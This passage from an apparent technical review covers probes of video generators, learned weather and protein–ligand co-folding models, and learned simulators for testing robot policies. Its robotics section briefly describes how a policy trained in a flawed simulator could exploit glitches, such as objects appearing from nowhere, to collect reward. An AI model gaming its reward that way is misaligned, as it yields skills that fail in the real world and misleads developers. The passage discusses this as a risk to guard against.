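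Probes on WAN-1.3B were right 81.27% of the time, compared with 71.36% for a version of V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA. Both figures are averages over all of a network's blocks, and WAN's was measured halfway between noise and the finished clip. WAN's best block reached 88.9%. The other two diffusion models also beat V-JEPA 2 on average. These results are evidence against the idea that a network learns to encode physical plausibility only if it predicts abstract representations.

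Linear probes on the VAE's latents did no better than guessing. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the transformer creates the signal itself, but the transformer computes its activations from the latents, so they must already contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't decode. The transformer makes the information easy to decode, which is what Li and colleagues require of a learned world model.

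Esmati and colleagues also used falling-ball clips from Kang and colleagues' simulator. Linear probes on the activations recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly in all three models, and its starting velocity with an R² of 0.88 in WAN and at least 0.99 in the other two. Both quantities are visible in the clip, so this shows that the networks track moving objects but does not show that they have learned how gravity acts on them.

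The comparison with V-JEPA 2 is less decisive than the ten-point gap suggests. V-JEPA's surprise test needs no examples labelled "possible" or "impossible", whereas every probe here learned from such labels. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) also reports that one comparison from the same year found that V-JEPA represented plausibility best, while another found that diffusion transformers did. Results may also depend on the kind of probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) used three kinds, from linear probes to ones that can follow changes over time.

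Impossible clips may also differ from possible ones in simple ways that have little to do with physics. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), probes on a video model's first layer classified plausibility with 69.8% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for its best layer. A first layer can do little processing, so those probes may have relied on basic visual cues.

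*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* points out that a diffusion model's output at every step implies an estimate of the finished clip. If a probe could read plausibility equally well from that estimate, finding it inside the network would add little. Earlier studies of video generators, including the one by Esmati and colleagues, did not compare probes of the network with probes of the estimate.

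### Why a generator can still show impossible events

A video generator can produce clips in which balls pass through walls even if a probe can reliably detect such events from the generator's activations. This is partly because the probe reads activations from a clip in which the ball and wall are already visible. Generation starts from noise, and the early steps settle the rough layout before there is a clear ball or wall to check.

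Training also puts little weight on such errors. A ball with a radius of 6 pixels covers about 113 of the 16,384 pixels in a 128-by-128 frame. If a network draws the ball entirely in the wrong place, it gets about 226 pixels wrong, or 1.4% of the frame. A network can often reduce its average error more by improving the background than by getting the ball's path right. Compression by the VAE changes these numbers, but the training objective still averages over the whole clip.

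The network may not use the information that the probes read. Its later blocks may rely on something else, as in the Rayworld experiment, where probes could read the discs' positions but edits along those probes failed. The probes' accuracy also depends on the number of steps. When Esmati and colleagues ran WAN backwards in 20 steps instead of 100, accuracy fell from 82% to 57%, although the clip that the model then reconstructed still looked faithful. A model can therefore produce good-looking video even when a probe can't easily read physics from its activations.

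Esmati and colleagues tested which blocks affect the physics of generated clips by adding random noise to one block at a time while WAN generated 180 scenes. Noise in blocks 3 to 5 made the clips least plausible, although the probes had worked best on block 22. The researchers suggest that the network establishes physical structure early, but that this structure becomes easy to detect only in later blocks. However, every later block depends on the early ones, so noise in the early blocks could damage a clip in many ways. The researchers also judged plausibility with their own probes, so no independent measurement confirmed that the physics had become worse. They acknowledge that their results are mostly correlational.

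*RigidBench* (2026) describes a more specific test on a Wan model. The videos came from a simulator, so the researchers knew the true physical state of every object. They trained probes to read this state from the network's activations, removed the directions the probes relied on, and measured how much worse the network became at removing noise. The network depended on the directions that matched position, which is good evidence that it uses information about where objects are. However, it needs this information just to draw objects in the right places. The objects' current motion, which matters more for predicting what happens next, was much harder to read.

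An edit would be more convincing if a researcher could calculate its consequences. Suppose a generator is producing a clip of a ball that rolls off a table 1.25 metres high at 4 metres per second. The ball should land after about 0.5 seconds, 2 metres from the table. The researcher changes the network's activations so that a probe reads half the speed, then measures the ball's motion in the finished clip with a separate program. The ball should now land 1 metre away, still after about 0.5 seconds, because its horizontal speed doesn't affect how long it falls. If the fall time changes too, the edit has probably made the network imitate a different familiar clip. A random change of the same size should not have the same effect, and the edit should also work at speeds outside the training range.

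Developers can use the information even if the generator doesn't use it. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* describes using probes during generation to discard implausible candidates early. Rädsch and colleagues cite other work that uses V-JEPA 2 as a reward signal to improve the physics of generated video. Either method could give users better clips without changing what the generator has learned.

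## Weather and molecular models outside their training data

Learned weather models predict real events far more reliably than video generators do. On many standard measures they now beat the best physics-based forecasts, using a tiny fraction of the computation. In chemistry, networks such as AlphaFold 3 predict how a possible drug will fit into a protein. These two fields offer the strongest case for judging a system by its usefulness. They also have theories and measurements that researchers can use to check what the networks have learned.

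### How a learned model steps the weather forward

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. A computer divides the atmosphere into a grid and moves the forecast forward in short time steps, solving equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture at each one. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023), the German model ICON needed 36-second steps on a 20-kilometre grid. Processes too small for the grid, such as individual thunderclouds, need separate approximate formulas.

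A learned model replaces this calculation with a neural network N:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

Here x is the state of the atmosphere and Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours. In Huawei's Pangu-Weather, x contains five quantities at each of 13 levels and four more at the surface, for about a million grid points, or roughly 72 million numbers in total. Huawei trained the model on 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. For a five-day forecast, the 24-hour version runs five times, and each output becomes the next input.

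The network contains no equations of motion, but it still depends on physics-based models. One helped produce its training data, and most learned models start from a state that a physics-based system estimates. The network saves computing time in the forecast itself. Selz and Craig's sets of forecasts took 16 processor-core hours with Pangu-Weather and 2,900 with ICON at a similar resolution.

### Skill in daily use

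The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run its learned model, AIFS, as a regular service since 2025 alongside its physics-based model, the IFS. *AICON* (2026) describes another global learned model in operational use.

Forecasting centres usually produce an ensemble, a set of perhaps 50 forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the weather is. A common measure of an ensemble's quality is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

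CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is what happened, X and X′ are two forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble, and E is the average. A lower score is better. If the temperature reaches 38 degrees, a single forecast of 36 scores 2. An ensemble of two forecasts, 34 and 38, also averages 36 but scores 2 − 1 = 1, because one of its forecasts was 38. ECMWF trained the ensemble version, AIFS-ENS, with a score of this kind (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026, *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*).

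*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, with the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using land temperatures from 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's CRPS, a measure of error in probabilistic forecasts, was 25% lower than the IFS's, and GenCast's was 17% lower. A simple statistical correction to the IFS's average and spread at each location lowered its CRPS by 14%. More than half of WeatherNext 2's improvement was therefore available without a learned weather model, though the rest is still a large gain by forecasting standards.

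### Disturbing an artificial atmosphere

Forecast scores don't show whether a network has learned how air moves or only which weather maps tend to follow which. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tried to find out by giving Pangu-Weather situations unlike anything in its training data. They started from an average winter or summer atmosphere x̄, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. The network would normally predict some change even from this average, so they subtracted that change at every step:

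x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄]

If x(t) is x̄, the result is also x̄, so when Hakim and Masanam add a disturbance in one place, any change that follows must come from it. Nothing in the network's training prevents a local disturbance from changing the weather everywhere in a single step, and they expected this to happen.

When researchers changed a weather network's starting conditions, the effects spread outward much as theory predicts. In the hardest test, they added an area of low pressure about 5 kilometres up over the North Pacific, without the winds that would normally circle it. Air should start to flow into the low, and the Earth's rotation should turn it to the right until it circles the low. After one hour, the network predicted winds of about 5 metres per second towards the low. After three hours they were about twice as fast and had turned clockwise, and after six they blew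 almost parallel to the lines of equal pressure. At the equator, where the turning effect disappears, the winds turned more slowly.

Three separately trained versions of Pangu-Weather, with time steps of one, three and six hours, made these predictions. The atmosphere outside the tropics is rarely so far out of balance, so the networks seem unlikely to have produced this sequence by copying similar maps from their training data.

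In another experiment, Hakim and Masanam placed low-pressure areas of different strengths in the tropical Atlantic. Those less than about 5 hectopascals below normal did not intensify, while stronger ones grew into hurricanes. When they removed all water vapour from the air, even a strong disturbance died out. Real hurricanes get their energy from the condensation of water vapour, which Pangu-Weather doesn't calculate explicitly, so this result may reflect only a learned association between hurricanes and moist air. In a fourth experiment, slight but steady heating of the tropics produced a pattern of waves that reached both hemispheres over 20 days, again much as theory predicts.

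The agreement is mostly qualitative, and Hakim and Masanam didn't run the same experiments on a physics-based model. Even so, Pangu-Weather did much better than the orbit network, whose predicted forces made no physical sense. But Pangu-Weather had an easier task, since it only had to predict the next state, as in training, and not a new quantity such as force.

### The missing butterfly effect

Physics-based models and Pangu-Weather give different results for how very small errors grow. In the real atmosphere, a tiny error in the starting state should grow extremely fast in thunderstorms, then spread to larger weather systems, which is known as the butterfly effect. Because smaller errors grow faster at first, better measurements eventually stop improving forecasts, and the theoretical limit of useful forecasts is about two weeks.

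Selz and Craig ran two sets of ensembles from slightly different starting states. The differences matched the uncertainty in current measurements in one set and were 1,000 times smaller in the other. The researchers measured the spread of the predicted winds by adding the variances of the east-west and north-south components. Variance squares the differences, so the second set began with a spread a million times smaller.

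In ICON, the tiny differences grew very rapidly and closed much of that gap. In Pangu-Weather, the spread grew over three days by a factor of 2.3 in the first set and 3.1 in the second. This left the second set's spread about 740,000 times smaller than the first's, and about 100,000 times too small compared with ICON's. Anyone who relied on Pangu-Weather would conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

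With today's measurement errors, the two models roughly agreed. Sidik's *AI Meets Its Match*, an article in the Earth science magazine *Eos*, explains that these errors are still large enough to make the butterfly effect unimportant for current forecasts. Selz and Craig estimate that the effect would dominate if the errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. The failure therefore matters little to someone checking next week's weather, but it would matter a great deal to an agency using Pangu-Weather to decide whether much better satellites were worth the cost.

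A follow-up study, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026), tested six models, including GenCast and NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves physical equations for the large-scale flow. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Tiny errors grew quickly in some models, but only because of numerical noise, and in certain models this growth depended on the type of processor.

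*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, by Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), traces the failure to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They trained identical networks on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on every variable at very short intervals reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but they predicted the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained on the slow variables alone at longer intervals. The researchers think the networks trained only on slow variables learn the average effect of the fast processes without picking up the errors those processes amplify.

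The official versions of Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. With 24-hour steps, its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, but tiny errors grew slowly. With one-hour steps, tiny errors grew quickly, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret because the one-hour version runs 24 times as often and its own mistakes build up. The one-hour version also generated small-scale variations that are barely present in ERA5.

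Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards. Physical equations fail almost at once when a computer runs them in reverse, because friction and mixing, which normally smooth out differences, then amplify them. Yet a network trained on ERA5 gave useful estimates of the weather up to 6.5 days in the past, compared with 9.1 days ahead for forecasts. The network seems to have learned the behaviour of a smoother atmosphere than the real one, rather than only a sequence of pictures that can be played in either direction. The researchers reject the second explanation, partly because of experiments like Hakim and Masanam's.

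If so, the network forecasts well partly because it leaves out some of the physics. This fits the theory of value equivalence, in which a model with limited capacity can perform better at its task by leaving out what the task doesn't require. Chen and colleagues found another omission in three learned models, AIFS-ENS, GenCast and FourCastNet 3. All three predicted realistic amounts of wind energy at each scale but not the expected transfer of energy from small scales to large ones. The study covered only one starting date.

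### Storms removed from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained several versions of FourCastNet, a learned weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, controlling which storms each version saw. One version received all the data. Another had no storms of Category 3 or above on the five-category scale of hurricane strength, and others lacked them only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The researchers then tested these versions on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, which requires one-minute winds of at least 252 kilometres per hour.

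All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so the usual scores did not show that the version trained without any strong storms could not forecast the Category 5 storms. But Sun and colleagues report that versions trained without strong storms in one ocean showed some skill there, apparently because they had learned from storms elsewhere.

This is unusually direct evidence of how far a network's learning extends. FourCastNet had learned something about hurricanes that carried over to a new place, but it couldn't extrapolate from weaker storms to how the strongest ones develop. Hakim and Masanam's hurricane results don't contradict this, because Pangu-Weather had trained on strong storms. But FourCastNet is an older model that produces one forecast at a time, so the result may not hold for newer ensembles.

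AI weather models can also struggle to predict unusual storm paths. Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models. But it did worse than those models on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025).

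Newer ensembles are considerably better at predicting where storms will go. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and checked how much probability the map gave to the storm's true position. In 2025, WeatherNext 2 (called FGN in the paper) beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast beat the ECMWF ensemble on 78%.

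Both learned models still underestimated the strongest winds. Their developers had trained them first on ERA5, which underestimates hurricane winds, and then on ECMWF's operational data, where the storms are stronger. The predicted intensities stayed closer to ERA5's, which suggests that the weak winds come at least partly from the earlier training data, not simply from an inability to represent strong storms. After Chalumeau and colleagues adjusted for the difference in intensity, the models reproduced how wind and pressure vary together in the operational data. A model can therefore capture a physical relationship approximately and still underestimate wind speed by a dangerous amount.

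### Record heat and what counts as a fair test

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared learned models with ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution forecast on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The learned models did worse, and they underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much. Zhang says in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that the models behave as if they had an "implicit ceiling" at the extremes in their training data, which covered 1979 to 2017.

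Wessel and colleagues reply that this comparison was unfair, because most learned models in such studies give a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34 or 40 degrees, and the current record is 39. A forecast of 37 minimises the expected squared error, at 9, whereas a forecast of 40 gives 18. A network trained this way would not predict a new record, even if it had learned that the chance of one was 50%. ECMWF's high-resolution forecast is one physically possible future, so it can reach 40.

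They therefore compared ensembles, which can express that 50% chance directly. They counted a temperature as a record if it was above anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and time of day. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 otherwise). The table shows how much each ensemble improved on the IFS three days ahead. It also gives the share of records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, over lead times from 12 hours to five days, and the ratio of observed to forecast records.

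| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score | Records hotter than every forecast | Records observed per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| IFS with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The learned ensembles clearly did better than the IFS. The correction reduced missed records just as much, but partly by forecasting too many records.

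These results depend on which data are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the starting states of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts, which contained 795,818 record-breaking cases in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 cases appeared in both. The learned models had no consistent advantage when judged against ERA5, but they were ahead again when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, with Brier scores for records 7% to 19% better than the IFS's. They missed about half of the station records entirely, compared with 62–63% for the IFS.

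The study weakens the claim that learned models can't forecast records, but it doesn't show that they can extrapolate. A temperature that breaks London's record may be ordinary in Madrid, and a record for January may be ordinary in April. A network could forecast such records by using what it learned from other places and seasons, just as FourCastNet used storms from other oceans. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't settle whether the models can extrapolate. They also studied only one year and one variable, temperature, which is much smoother than rainfall or hurricane winds.

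### How co-folding models place a molecule in a protein

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein and changing what the protein does. A co-folding model takes the protein's amino acid sequence and the chemical structure of a small molecule, called a ligand, and predicts the protein's shape and the ligand's position at the same time, giving coordinates for the atoms of both. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and the Boltz models are diffusion models, like most video generators, so they can produce several possible arrangements. They learned mainly from measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

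The older method, docking, starts with a known protein structure. According to *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, most docking programs keep the protein rigid and let only the ligand bend. They try many positions and rank them with a formula that approximates the physical forces.

To score a predicted position, or pose, researchers line up the predicted and measured proteins and calculate

RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n]

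where each d is the distance between a ligand atom's predicted and measured positions. A pose usually counts as correct if the result is below 2 ångströms, a little more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. AlphaFold 3 met this standard for 80.5% of the complexes in a widely used test set and for 93.2% when it was told which pocket to use, as *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports. Morehead and Cheng (2024) also found that co-folding generally beat docking, but that AlphaFold 3 still had trouble with unfamiliar poses.

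### Unfamiliar ligands and blocked pockets

An average score of 80% is weak evidence of how a model will perform on new drugs if most test cases resemble known structures. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on about 2,600 complexes published after the models' training data ended. They graded each complex by how closely its ligand and pocket resembled a training example.

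Accuracy fell steadily as resemblance to the training data decreased. For the least familiar poses, success dropped to about 20%, according to IPT's *Co-Folding Models*, a trade press article. That figure is fairly uncertain because unfamiliar cases are scarce. The benchmark's page on Polaris lists only 76 complexes in the least similar group, compared with 477 in the most similar. With 76 cases, a measured rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

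An earlier version of the paper, *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, concluded that the models largely memorise poses. The decline in accuracy on unfamiliar ligands doesn't prove that by itself, since those ligands might also be harder for other reasons, such as being more flexible. Stronger evidence is that the models did worst on ligands they had seen in only one pocket, and somewhat better on common helper molecules that bind to many proteins. A model that has seen a ligand in only one pocket has little basis for separating the ligand's properties from the pocket's.

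Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested co-folding models on altered proteins. They changed amino acids in the binding site so that the ligand should no longer bind there, in some cases by filling the pocket. A model that had learned the relevant forces should move the ligand elsewhere or report low confidence. The models still predicted poses with high confidence where binding was physically impossible.

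A co-folding program has to put the ligand somewhere, and its training structures show ligands that did bind. It has had little chance to learn when a ligand won't bind, much as the taxi models trained on shortest paths had no examples of wrong turns. That may explain the mistake, but it doesn't make the prediction safer to use. The high confidence is the more serious problem, because a chemist would normally use it to decide which poses to trust.

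A later study found better results. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 on ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Researchers determined all 557 structures after the models' training data ended. Each model placed more than half of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their measured positions. But structures of Mac1 itself were already public, so the study mainly tested new ligands in a known binding pocket. This is common in drug development, where chemists may try hundreds of variations on a molecule for one protein.

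The models could place a ligand correctly in Mac1 even when they got the protein's shape wrong, according to a review published with *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes*, a later version of the study. They also failed to predict rare changes in that shape. A real ligand and protein have to fit together, so a correct pose in the wrong protein shape suggests that the model didn't work out the pose from the forces between them.

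### Checks that suit each kind of failure

The evidence that a network has recovered physical structure is stronger for weather than for molecules, probably in large part because of the data. The same physics applies over every ocean, so a network can learn about Atlantic storms from Pacific ones, and each day of ERA5 supplies examples at a million grid points. Protein pockets vary much more, and many ligands appear in only a few known structures. Škrinjar and colleagues suggest adding data on ligands that don't bind, which would address the weakness that Masters and colleagues exposed.

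Forecasters can also find mistakes much sooner, because they learn within days whether a forecast was right. They can then adjust a model's probabilities if it predicts too many or too few storms. For hurricanes, it is sensible to give the learned ensembles more weight on the track and the physics-based ensemble more weight on the peak winds. Sebastian Engelke, one of Zhang's co-authors, says in a press release from KIT (2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events, but the results of Wessel and colleagues are evidence against this for record heat.

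Some uses of learned weather models can't be checked against later observations. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until a learned model sent it on a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The resulting storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Simulated storms like this could help engineers and insurers plan, but FourCastNet's failure on unfamiliar storms is a reason for caution. Hakim and Masanam had already proposed trying many ideas quickly on a learned model and then running the promising ones on a physics-based model, which would be a suitable safeguard here.

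Chemists can similarly check a pose before trusting it, by looking up how closely the ligand and pocket resemble known structures and making sure that no atoms overlap. Škrinjar and colleagues found that a model sometimes generates the right pose but ranks a wrong one above it, so re-ranking the poses with a physics-based formula may help. The review of the Mac1 study recommends a different combination, using co-folding to predict the poses of known ligands and docking to choose which new molecules to test first. Chemists can also rerun the prediction with the pocket blocked, as Masters and colleagues did. If the ligand stays in place and the model's confidence stays high, the original pose needs support from a lab experiment before anyone designs a drug around it.

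## Using learned simulators to test robots and cars

Developers of robots and self-driving cars need simulators that predict how the world will respond to a machine's choices. A weather model doesn't have to do this, because a forecast doesn't change the weather. Real tests are slow and sometimes dangerous. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project in which 2,500 robot trials took 100 hours of human work. Engineers can write a simulator by hand, but they have to model every object, and soft objects and liquids are particularly difficult. A learned simulator could avoid most of that work if its predictions were good enough.

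### A trial inside a generated video

The system under test is a control policy, a program that receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the banana in the bowl" and chooses the robot's movements. A simulated trial has five steps:

1. A researcher gives the policy and the simulator the same starting image.
2. The policy chooses its next actions, perhaps for one second.
3. The simulator, usually a video generator with extra training on robot recordings, generates what the cameras would show if the robot carried out those actions.
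4. The policy receives the generated images as if they were real and chooses again. This continues until the trial ends.
5. A person or another model watches the video and records a success or a failure.

The success rate over many such trials serves as an estimate of the real one. To check the estimate, researchers run the same policies on real robots and compare the results. They often report a correlation and a measure of ranking mistakes called mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). To calculate MMRV, they compare each policy with those that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, find the largest difference in real success rate, and average these differences over all policies.

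Suppose three policies succeed in 70%, 60% and 30% of real trials, and in 50%, 55% and 20% of simulated ones. The simulator ranks the first two in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 10 percentage points. The MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or about 0.07, where 0 is perfect.

### Results on real robots and in Minecraft

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the largest comparison of simulated and real trials in this section. The team further trained the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings so that it could generate four matching camera views from a starting image and a series of robot positions. The team then used this simulator to test eight policies on five tasks for a two-armed robot, and checked the results with more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar conditions, the simulator ranked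 the policies accurately, and its success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were too low throughout.

To test unfamiliar conditions, the team also used an image editor to add coloured cloths, soft toys or new objects to the starting images, then rebuilt the same scenes with real props. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would reduce performance least, a changed background would reduce it more, and having to pick up an unfamiliar object would reduce it most. The MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a more familiar banana.

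*WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested four policies on five tasks, both in a learned simulator and in over 1,000 real trials. Three of the tasks were also run in a hand-built simulator with the same type of robot. On those three, the average correlation with real success was 0.942 for the learned simulator and 0.411 for the hand-built one. With only four policies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.95 to be statistically significant, and the learned simulator's did so on two of the three tasks.

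Unusually, WorldEval's simulator receives activations from inside the policy instead of the movements the policy chooses. A policy could therefore score badly because its activations are unusual, without the simulator predicting anything about its movements. When Li and colleagues replaced the activations with a standard compressed code for the actions, the correlation was −0.862, so better policies tended to get worse scores.

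A third project, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), also found that its simulator preserved the ranking of policies. The simulator reproduced the robot arm's movements well but was less accurate with the objects the arm touched.

Training a policy inside a learned simulator is more demanding than testing one there. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used their Dreamer 4 system to train a policy in a learned simulator of the video game Minecraft. They trained the simulator on 2,541 hours of recorded play. The policy first learned to imitate the players, then practised only on the simulator's predictions. They tested the policy in the real game, in 1,000 episodes of one hour each.

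Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of the episodes, or about seven times. An experienced person needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find one. The agent made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for a policy that started from a pretrained vision-language model and only imitated players. Practice in the simulator also made the agent faster and more successful. So the simulator had captured enough of the game to improve a policy, even though its memory covered only 9.6 seconds.

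Driving companies have similar aims. The Gemini team cites GAIA-3, a 2025 system from the self-driving company Wayve, as another demonstration that developers can evaluate safety with generated and edited scenes. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) write in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that the use of such results as evidence is spreading faster than principled criteria for trusting them.

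### Following actions and looking realistic

Developers often judge video generators by how realistic their clips look. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether realistic generators also help an agent plan. In one task, an agent in a simulated house had to identify a partly hidden object. It proposed several movements, used a video model to predict what it would see after each, and chose one.

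The agent succeeded 50.3% of the time without a video model and 58.3% with Wan2.1, a generator with 14 billion parameters. SVD, a model about a tenth of that size, reached 61.0% after extra training on recordings of actions and the views that followed. The same training raised Wan2.1 to 62.6%. Across models, the agent succeeded more often when the generated video followed the specified actions more closely, while higher scores for visual quality did not reliably come with more success. However, Runway Gen4, a commercial model that received only text prompts and no action training, had the highest success rate, 64.8%.

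Zhang and colleagues measured control by how closely the predicted view matched the true view after the same action. To score well, a model must predict the contents of the scene as well as follow the command, so the result is better evidence for the value of accurately predicting an action's effects than for the value of following commands alone. The benefit also depended on the task and the policy. When a robot arm handled objects, the best video model raised a strong policy's success rate only from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 episodes. A weaker policy improved from 24.0% to 44.7%.

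Other work partly agrees. In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual scores but only limited gains on measures specific to robots. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) concludes that how plausible a model's video looks is a weak guide to how useful the model is for control. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) questions the assumption that models that score higher on video realism are better simulators.

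Ma and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. They studied 324,000 segments of simulated robot trials and found a correlation of 0.78 between measures of visual fidelity and a human score for how well each simulator judged policies. But two of the score's three points were for predicting the right outcome and one was for a faithful-looking video, so some of the correlation came from how the score was defined. Some measures of appearance were misleading. Background steadiness had a correlation of −0.45, because a frozen picture has a perfectly steady background but doesn't respond to any action.

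### When a new policy leaves the data

A simulator learns the results of actions that earlier drivers or robots chose, but a new policy may choose different ones. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. For example, a simulator trained on recordings of careful drivers, who brake hard only when something is in the way, has almost no examples of hard braking on an empty road. If a new policy brakes hard there, the simulator might generate an obstacle, because obstacles and hard braking occurred together in the recordings. Testers would then wrongly credit the policy with avoiding a collision.

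The gap between simulated and real performance misleads developers most when they search for the policy with the highest simulated score. If 100 policies all succeed in 50% of real trials, and the simulator's estimate for each is wrong by a random amount, typically about 5 percentage points, the best-looking policy will appear to succeed in about 62% of trials even though it is no better than the others. Training searches much more thoroughly than choosing among 100 policies does, because it keeps changing the policy in whatever direction raises the score.

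In the Veo simulator, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. If a policy trained there earned a reward for every object on the table, it could learn movements that make objects appear in the simulator but not on a real table. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, warn that agents can exploit such flaws instead of learning skills that carry over to the real world.

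Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the policy close to the data. During practice, Dreamer 4 was penalised for choosing actions that its earlier, imitating version would have been unlikely to choose. Hafner and colleagues also trained the simulator's predictions on ordinary recordings and left out a second set selected because the players had completed a task. A simulator trained on mostly successful play might predict success too often. Chen and Zhu describe other methods that penalise a plan for entering states unlike the training data. However, a policy that stays near recorded behaviour is less likely to find a much better strategy.

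### Rankings, success rates and rare accidents

A correct ranking is enough for a developer deciding which of two policies to improve further, but someone deciding whether to put a robot in a kitchen also needs accurate success rates. If three policies succeed in 90%, 60% and 30% of real trials, and a simulator gives them 45%, 30% and 15%, it has a perfect correlation and an MMRV of 0 even though every estimate is half the true rate. The Gemini team's simulator also underestimated success. Such an error may delay a good robot, while an overestimate could put a bad one into use.

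Developers can correct a simulator's constant error by running some real trials, but errors about rare accidents are harder to correct. A policy that injures someone once in 10,000 trials has an 85% chance of completing 1,600 real trials without an injury, so a simulator's agreement with those trials on ordinary success is almost no evidence that it predicts the injury risk correctly. The recordings used to train the simulator will also contain few such accidents.

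Simulators can still help people find particular dangers. The Gemini team generated scenes with hazards and watched what the policy did. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand. In another scene, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The team repeated these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. This is good evidence that the simulator can reveal real faults, but the examples don't show how many it misses. Even a simulator that misses few dangers may be inadequate for approving a policy, though it would be very useful for improving one.

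WorldEval's "safety detector" treats a collapse in the generated video as a warning. When a faulty policy made a real robot throw both arms upwards, the video collapsed into a mosaic. This may be a useful sign that the policy's activations are abnormal, but the simulator did not predict the dangerous movement. A policy with ordinary-looking activations could do something dangerous without causing a collapse.

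### How far a small error can grow

Reinforcement learning has a result, the simulation lemma, that limits how much a simulator's errors can distort a policy's long-run value. It goes back to work by the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. In one common form,

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γεR / (1 − γ)²

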